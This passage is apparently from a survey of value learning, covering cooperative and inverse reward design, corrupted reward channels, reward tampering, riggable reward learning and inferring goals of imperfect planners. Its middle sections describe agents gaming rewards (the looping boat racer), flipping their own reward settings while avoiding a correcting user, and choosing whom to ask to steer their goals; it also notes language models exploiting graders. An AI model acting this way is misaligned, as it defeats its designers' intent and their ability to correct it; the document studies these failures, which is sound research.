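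Potential shaping cannot fix the vacuum cleaner's reward, because it preserves the best policy, and the best policy under that reward is already wrong. From 2016, researchers instead treated the goal as whatever the person wants, which the robot does not know exactly. Under this approach, a demonstration, a written reward or a reward signal is only evidence about the goal.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

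Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) began *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with two faults in the plan of inferring a person's reward and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning will learn that they want coffee, and if given that reward it will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, IRL assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and lets the learner try.

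Cooperative IRL is a game for two players, a human and a robot. The dynamics T(s′|s, aᴴ, aᴿ) depend on the actions of both, and the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on a fixed parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The first state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. After that, both players see every state and action, and both receive the same reward. The game has no explicit rules for teaching or learning, but both are worthwhile because the robot can increase the shared reward once it knows more about θ.

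Finding the best joint plan for players who have different information is usually very hard. This game is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which does not change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game is equivalent to a problem with a single decision maker who cannot see θ, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. In that problem, θ is a hidden part of the state, so uncertainty about the goal becomes uncertainty about the environment. The result assumes that the human and robot can agree on their policies before the game starts, which real people and robots cannot do.

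A small example shows why an expert who ignores the robot can be a poor teacher. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. An expert acting alone makes two of whichever item they prefer, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

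Suppose θ = 0.49. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own work is worth 1, but the robot infers that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.02 on the person's work and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

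Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid, with simulated people and a robot that used maximum entropy IRL. The expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher gave up some reward to follow a path close to the average behaviour the robot would expect from someone with the true reward. In one example, the teacher visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot inferred the reward more accurately from the teacher than from the expert, and lost less value when it acted alone.

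The robot learned best when it assumed the demonstrations were moderately noisy. Purely random choices would give it no information about the reward, and near-perfect choices would be consistent with too many rewards for the teacher to single one out.

People may or may not teach when they demonstrate a task, so a designer has to decide which to expect. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares robots that take demonstrations literally with robots that expect lessons. It proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot paired with a human who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects lessons paired with a human who does not teach. The proof starts with a literal robot and a human who just does the task. Because this robot's assumption about the human is correct, a robot that expects lessons can do no better with the same human. If the human instead adapts to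 the literal robot by teaching, the pair can do no worse. A designer who is unsure whether people will teach therefore has a reason to build the literal robot.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to rewards that people write down. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well on both, but she never thought about lava. The value her reward gives lava is therefore arbitrary, and if the robot later comes across lava, it may drive straight in. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass, so the robot should not conclude from Alice's reward that lava is harmless.

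Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good, according to the true reward, in the environment the designer has in mind. As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the designer writes the weights w̃ for an environment M̃, the probability that the true weights are w is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

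Here φ̃ contains the expected feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward in M̃, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and P(w) is the prior. The denominator Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. This stops the method from favouring a set of weights just because they give every possible behaviour a high reward.

Suppose M̃ has two routes to the target. One is six steps, all on dirt, and the other is four steps, two of them on grass. Each step has a reward of −1. Alice can either write a heavy penalty for grass, which makes the robot take the long route, or leave grass out of the reward. The robot initially considers it equally likely that each step on grass truly lowers the reward by a further 3 and that grass makes no difference. With β = 1, Alice would write the penalty with probability 98% if grass truly lowers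 the reward and 12% if it does not. If she writes the penalty, the probability that grass truly lowers the reward rises from 50% to 89%.

Neither route crosses lava, so the formula multiplies any weight on lava by zero in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay the same as in the prior, whatever Alice writes.

The denominator is hard to compute because it requires solving a separate planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it with a sample of rewards. They also tried a simpler method, which runs maximum entropy IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces.

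The robot must also use its uncertainty when it plans. If it maximises expected reward, it simply follows the mean reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result, and may still cross the lava. In the experiments it instead sampled plausible rewards and planned for the worst one, chosen separately at each time step. This requires a reference point, because adding a constant to one of the rewards can change which is worst. The average features of the robot's behaviour in the design environment worked best as the reference point.

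The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version the robot had a lava detector, but nothing in the design maps showed whether lava was good or bad. In another version, two sensors agreed about every square of the design maps, but in the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both versions, a robot that followed the written reward literally could end up in the lava, while a robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

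A harder version had no lava detector, only 50 numbers of raw sensor data for each square. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, the results were much the same as before. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier could label lava as "target", which kept the robot from treating it as unfamiliar.

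This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things. It would steer around a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask the designer further questions. The designer can also supply more evidence at the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines these rewards by treating them as observations of one true reward. This took the designers less effort and led to better behaviour than writing one reward for all the environments.

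None of this helps if the true reward is not among the candidates. For example, if the features are the colour values of each square, a weighted sum of them probably cannot express "avoid lava". But the candidates do not have to be weighted sums. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that Bayesian inference over them is feasible.

### Corrupted reward channels

Inverse reward design assumes that the robot knows which reward the designer wrote, but many agents see only a stream of reward numbers, some of which may be wrong. For example, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning boat would.

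Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described such cases with two reward functions. The true reward Ṙ(s) measures what the designers want, and the observed reward R̂(s) is the number the agent receives:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The corruption function C_s can differ between states. In most of the boat race it leaves the reward unchanged, but in the lagoon it turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward. Visiting a state many times averages out ordinary noise but not this kind of error.

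"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) measures an agent's regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything about the problem. Its "no free lunch" theorem says that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. Suppose a household robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0 for baking a cake, and cannot tell whether these numbers are correct or a fault has reversed them. Whichever it does, its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 per step. If it always showers, it earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other. If it divides its time equally, it earns an average of 0.5 per step in both, and no policy can guarantee more.

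Everitt and colleagues also found that limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to solve the problem, even when high rewards are common and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward can end up in a corrupt state, earning almost no true reward. So can a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt and settles where the evidence looks best. Treating rewards as evidence therefore helps only if the agent has some way to check them.

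One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states too. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. The agent can learn about both states from either one, and in both it observes that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. These values must be correct, because an error would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would observe the 0 only in state 1 and the 1 only in state 2, so it could rule out only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards.

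If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from more than 2q states, by majority vote. A single observation from a state known to be safe is also enough. If one of these conditions holds for every state, the average regret per step falls to zero. Everitt and colleagues thought that stories about human behaviour, or human evaluations made in the laboratory, could realistically meet the conditions. Cooperative IRL often would not, because the robot sees only what the human does in the current state. If it misreads the human there, it may wrongly conclude that the human wants to stay. The guarantee also covers only faults in the agent's sensors, not people's systematic mistakes.

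When richer feedback is not available, an agent can choose at random among good states instead of looking for the best one. A quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If high rewards are common and at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the average regret is at most

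$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06, compared with almost 1 for the agents that look for the best state. The randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximising agent prefers.

One experiment used a grid of 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. Q-learning and softmax Q-learning both learn action values by trial and error, but the softmax version chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

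| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because a run could still end on the corrupt tile. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile are above any of the three thresholds, so in theory the choice of threshold should not matter, and the averages should be 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results were fairly close to these values with two or four goal tiles, but with one goal tile the higher thresholds did far worse. The method depends on good states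 outnumbering corrupt ones, and Everitt and colleagues had no practical version for large problems.

### When the environment contains the reward function

In this model, the agent can visit a corrupt state but cannot change how its reward is computed, following the usual rule that this computation lies outside the agent. But in practice, the reward function is usually a program on a computer, and the agent may be able to affect that computer like anything else in the world.

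*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the settings of the reward function as part of the environment. At time t the agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ stands for the current settings, but the designers intend R(Sₜ; Θ*), with Θ* the right settings. The agent's actions can change Θₜ as well as the rest of the state.

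In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its designers want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. One square sets whether each rock in the goal area counts as +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. Stepping on either square flips its setting. At first the settings wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds, but the user corrects them if the agent visits the user's square. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

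If someone describes this whole grid, including the settings, as an ordinary MDP, the agent has simply found the optimal policy. Its behaviour counts as tampering only because people regard two of the squares as a reward function and intend the agent to treat them in a certain way. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an ordinary MDP does not contain enough information to determine whether an agent is tampering. The division between environment and reward is still useful, but it depends on what the designers intend, so one cannot infer it from the physical system.

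One remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by the current settings. At time k it chooses a plan that maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t, so it gains nothing directly by changing later settings to give higher rewards. But if it foresees that its later actions will follow the later settings, it has a reason to keep the settings as they are. This protects the settings from accidents, but in the example the agent also avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as though it will always follow the current settings, it neither steps on the settings to change them nor avoids the user, so the user can correct the settings.

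Even the second design is safe only under certain assumptions. For example, if others can see the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. It also cares only about its current goal, so it may get into a position from which it cannot achieve a later one. (The programs that grade language models during training are reward machinery of this kind, and models have learned to exploit them.)

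### Agents that influence what they learn to want

An agent may also influence its goal without touching any machinery, by choosing whom to ask about it. In *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, Armstrong (2017) defined reward learning as any rule that takes a complete history of actions and observations and gives a probability for each candidate reward function. The environment itself has no reward, as in an MDP\R, though the agent may see only part of the state. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) used this definition to study agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is.

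In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker gives a reward of 10 if the child wants to be a banker, and succeeding as a doctor gives 1 if the child wants to be a doctor. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and who wants the most reward, will ask the mother. This hardly counts as learning, since the child is choosing the answer. Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though this wastes a point under both reward functions.

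A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the reward function that it expects to learn. Formally, for any history h so far, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h,\pi)\,e(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy π, where hₙ is a complete history and e(hₙ) is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after hₙ. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This requires a fixed rule P(R|μ) that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, so that

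$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n)$$

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in but cannot change which reward is right in that environment. Cooperative IRL is uninfluenceable because the reward parameter θ is drawn at random before either player acts. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent says "banker" half the time. It is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on which parent the child asks.

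An unriggable process can still be manipulated in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward for losing instead. The probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

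*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that unriggable processes the agent can influence usually become riggable once the agent learns something extra. For example, if the child overhears that the mother will say "banker", asking her is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 5.5 on average.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest using a counterfactual to make a reward-learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to follow whatever reward is in an envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to follow the reward that would have been in the envelope if the agent had never been switched on. In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent pursues the reward it would have learned by following that policy.

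They tested this on a grid with the father one step west of the agent and the mother two steps east. Money is one step north and worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope is one step south and worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The standard agent gives each career equal weight until it has asked, then accepts the first answer it hears.

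| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

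In the first case, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because the answer counts only if it asks. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its expected reward. In the third, it asks the father only because he is closer.

An uninfluenceable process can still lead to a bad goal. *Reward function learning* gives the examples of doing whatever an infant says and doing the opposite of what an adult wants. Requiring a process to be uninfluenceable also conflicts with much of what makes human feedback useful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. In a reply to a comment on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong adds that asking people about their preferences helps them discover those preferences and form new ones. Forming new preferences is necessary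 because people's existing ones are often vague and contradictory, but it also gives an AI a way to manipulate people. It may therefore be worth accepting some rigging to get useful feedback.

An agent that cannot influence what it learns may still go too far to learn it sooner, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. They also point out that an agent that treats the intended reward as a hidden fact needs a model of how people's words and actions depend on that reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this model from experience, and the designer has to supply it. If the model is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction because it considers the correction uninformative.

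## 2016 to 2026: inferring the goals of people who plan imperfectly

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer needs a planner model, a rule for how the person turns a reward and an environment into actions. Ng and Russell assumed perfect planning, and most later work assumed the softmax rule, under which mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a learner that expects only random mistakes cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes the wrong bias can do worse. If it assumes the student overvalues immediate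 pleasure, it may infer that they enjoy writing through the night, and then delete the draft so that they can write it again.

Behaviour therefore depends on the environment, the reward and the planner. An observer who knows the environment must still infer both the reward and the planner from the same observations.

### One policy, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the case where the observer knows nothing about the planner. They define a planner p as any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

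Suppose the person in the two rooms always moves from A to B and always stays in B. All of these pairs are compatible with that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 0 in A, 1 in B |
| Minimises total reward | 0 in A, −1 in B |
| Goes to B and stays there, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others |

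Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, as a result, Everitt and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem applies to any robot that tries to serve a person who plans imperfectly.

Watching the person in more environments does not solve the problem. If an electrician swaps the buttons and the person now presses the other one to reach B, this is evidence against a planner that always presses the same buttons, but not against one that ignores the reward and goes to B in both environments. A perfect minimiser of −R also behaves exactly like a perfect maximiser of R in every environment.

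### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural reply is that some of these explanations are contrived, and that the observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then compared the simplest compatible pair, (p, R), with the planner that ignores rewards:

1. A program that describes (p, R) needs only a short addition to apply p to R, which produces the policy π.
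2. Another short addition turns π into a planner that always returns π, and pairs it with a reward of zero.
3. If c is the length of these additions, K(planner that ignores rewards, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

So no compatible pair is simpler than this one by more than c. A similar argument applies to the planner that looks only at immediate reward. For the minimiser, define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), and describing the reversed pair (−p, −R) takes only two extra minus signs. A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit can favour the intended pair over its reverse by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, and observing more behaviour does not change that factor.

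The constant c depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a single character encodes the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which the operations above are short. They also found that the problem remains when the measure of complexity includes running time.

Their stronger claim, that the intended pair is much more complex than the others, is only a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that the intended planner must specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. This makes the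 conjecture plausible, but even if it is false, simplicity is not enough to identify the intended pair, because if that pair is among the simplest, its reverse is too.

### How far modest assumptions go

People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data.

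They illustrate one possibility with a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew which parts of the procedure represented each. The parts of a brain are not labelled the way a program's variables may be.

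A learner's assumptions about people also affect what it counts as manipulation. If an advertisement gets people to buy something, a learner that assumes they are rational concludes that they wanted it. A learner that allows for influence can predict the same purchases while concluding that people's goals stayed the same and the advertisement made them act against those goals.

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the rewards for some tasks. Either of these additional assumptions counts against the reversed pair. Their learner trained a neural network to predict the person's policy from an environment and a reward, then adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

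The people were simulated, and moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some planned optimally, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as expected. Others were hyperbolic discounters, whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. If a reward d days away counts 1/(1 + d) times as much as one today, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefers $100 that day to $110 the next. One kind of hyperbolic discounter foresaw these reversals and the other did not. Each type appeared both with and without softmax noise.

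The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over the six types of person.

| How the learner modelled the person | No noise | Softmax noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal planner | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained on a softmax planner | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 |
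| Network and rewards learned together, without that start | 3 | 3 |
| Exact calculation in place of the network | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner and the rewards together failed almost completely unless it started from near optimal planning, as one would expect from the impossibility result. When it started there, it did about as well on average as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and nobody had to know which was better. Shah and colleagues nevertheless thought that the loss from using a network outweighed the gain from learning the biases, because exact calculation earned 98% for an optimal person and the networks earned about 87%. That comparison favours exact calculation, whose assumption was correct for this person but which did much worse when people were noisy.

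These scores are also limited evidence that the inferred rewards are correct, because a learner can do well on such a grid by identifying the best square and staying there, even if its rewards for the other squares are wrong. No real people took part, so the experiment does not show how often the assumptions hold outside a simulation.

A bias can help an observer infer a person's goals if the observer understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour does not reveal which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

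### Missing information and long-term plans

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans collected more everyday examples of how a model of a person's planning can be wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this may infer that they wanted a walk. If the learner doesn't account for forgetting, it may infer that a person who keeps resetting forgotten passwords enjoys doing so. Someone might take a drug that doesn't work because they believe it does, picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

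Steinhardt and Evans compared how two Bayesian learners interpret procrastination. In their example, someone has nine days to do a tedious task that takes 1 unit of effort, and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting slightly reduces the reward. The first learner assumed softmax noise around optimal behaviour, and the second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the first learner assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did it, this learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its original estimate. The second learner never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

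Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly, while one that infers the plan but makes two small mistakes about its timing gets 98%, so predictive accuracy favours the wrong goal. The details of the work may reveal its purpose, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner that inferred the purpose would not necessarily predict those details better, since a better account of the underlying mechanism does not always improve prediction. For example, language models that represented grammatical structure had done worse at predicting the next word than models that did not.

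The available data make this harder. Internet services often have short records of many people, but few records follow one person through a long plan. Even a long record may omit the part that explains the behaviour, such as the exam for which someone was reading course notes.

### False beliefs about the environment

A person may plan well but be wrong about what their actions do. Suppose the person in the two rooms wants to be in B and does not know that the electrician has swapped the buttons. In A they press "move" and stay there, and in B they press "stay" and go to A. An observer who knows about the swap sees optimal behaviour for someone who wants to be in A, and so infers the opposite of the true reward.

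Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. They watch a person do tasks whose rewards are already known, and assume softmax choices based on what the person believes about the dynamics. If the believed dynamics are T̂ and the reward for task i is Rᵢ, then

$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

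The method searches for the T̂ that makes the observed actions most probable while satisfying this equation for every task. The ordinary approach of fitting a model to what happened after each action would recover the real dynamics rather than the person's beliefs about them.

One task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because we can explain almost any action by supposing that the person thought it led straight to the target. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain behaviour aimed at different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person believes each action does what some available action really does. This helped when a simulated person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but gave mixed results when the confusion differed from place to place.

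Ordinary IRL could not learn the rewards of simulated people who mixed up the buttons, but it succeeded once it used the inferred beliefs. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The method inferred that they played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this inference in a program that worked out, for each key press, where the player expected the craft to go, and took the action that came closest to producing that result in the real game. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

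The study shows that the inferred dynamics were useful, but not that the players believed them. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to think through. The method also needs tasks with known rewards, which is reasonable for a game with flags but not when the reward is what one wants to find out.

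### Recovering an environment from behaviour

IRL uses the policy and the environment to infer the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed that one can also use the policy and the goals to infer the environment. Their agent accepts instructions such as "reach this state" or "do this, then that". For any instruction with up to n parts, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

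The idea is to give the agent a choice between two outcomes and see which one it pursues. Take the door that sticks, so that four attempts in five succeed. One could instruct the agent to make ten attempts and let it aim for either "more than k successes" or "at most k successes". A perfectly competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 7 and "at most k" when k is 8, which suggests a success rate of about 80%. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

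$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. The result does not depend on how the agent was built or trained. Richens and colleagues prove that it does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even an optimal one need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the dynamics with a low average error when the agents did well on average at long tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the recovered model is less accurate.

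This does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The theorem requires the agent to be competent, and that requirement takes the place of a planner model. An agent that tried to do the opposite of every instruction would not meet it. In a variant of the theorem, the agent has to do well only according to its own model of the world, and the method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. This is close to what Reddy and colleagues wanted to know about people, but it would be hard to give a person hundreds of precisely worded goals and have them pursue each one competently.

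### Which errors a learner can tolerate

No model of how a person plans will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. It is therefore more useful to ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

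Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem as follows. The learner assumes the planner model f, but the person really follows g. Given unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The learner tolerates the error if R′ is always equivalent to R. They prove that, if f gives an equivalent reward when it is correct, it tolerates g exactly when

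$$g=f\circ t$$

for some change of reward t that always produces an equivalent reward. In other words, the real person must act just as the assumed person would act with a different but equivalent reward.

The result depends on when two rewards count as equivalent. A strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this allows three changes to a reward: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and successor redistribution, which changes the rewards of the possible next states but keeps their average. Shaping and redistribution don't change softmax behaviour. Multiplication does, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the noise. A softmax learner can therefore misjudge how noisy the person is overall and still infer an equivalent reward, but it can't be wrong about anything else in how the person chooses. In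 the two rooms example, if the true λ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it concludes that B is worth 0.5 instead of 1, and still ranks every policy correctly.

A looser standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. If the softmax rule uses ordinary optimal action values and every action has some chance of being chosen, the learner can meet this standard as long as the person's most common actions in each state are the optimal ones. This is true of many people who plan imperfectly, but not of the procrastinator, who on most days waits when they should work.

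Both standards treat a reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between two rewards. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they are exact opposites after removing differences that do not affect the ranking. They conclude that very small errors in the planner model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

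The discount factor shows how this can happen. Suppose the person in the two rooms has γ = 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.6. A reward of 0 in A and about 0.83 in B explains the person's behaviour, and acting on it would do no harm. But to the learner, that reward plus potential shaping with γ = 0.6 explains the behaviour just as well. With Φ(A) = 100 and Φ(B) = 0, the shaping adds 60 for ending a step in A and subtracts 100 for starting one there. At the true discount factor, only 50 of the 60 cancels, which leaves an extra reward of 10 for every step that ends in A. Someone who plans with this reward at γ = 0.5 goes to A and stays there. If the learner assumed 0.501, a potential of 10,000 in A would have the same effect.

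Errors in the learner's model of the dynamics can have the same effect through successor redistribution. If the model says that a door opens 80% of the time, a reward of 100 for each success and −400 for each failure averages zero. If the door really opens 81% of the time, the same reward averages 5 per attempt.

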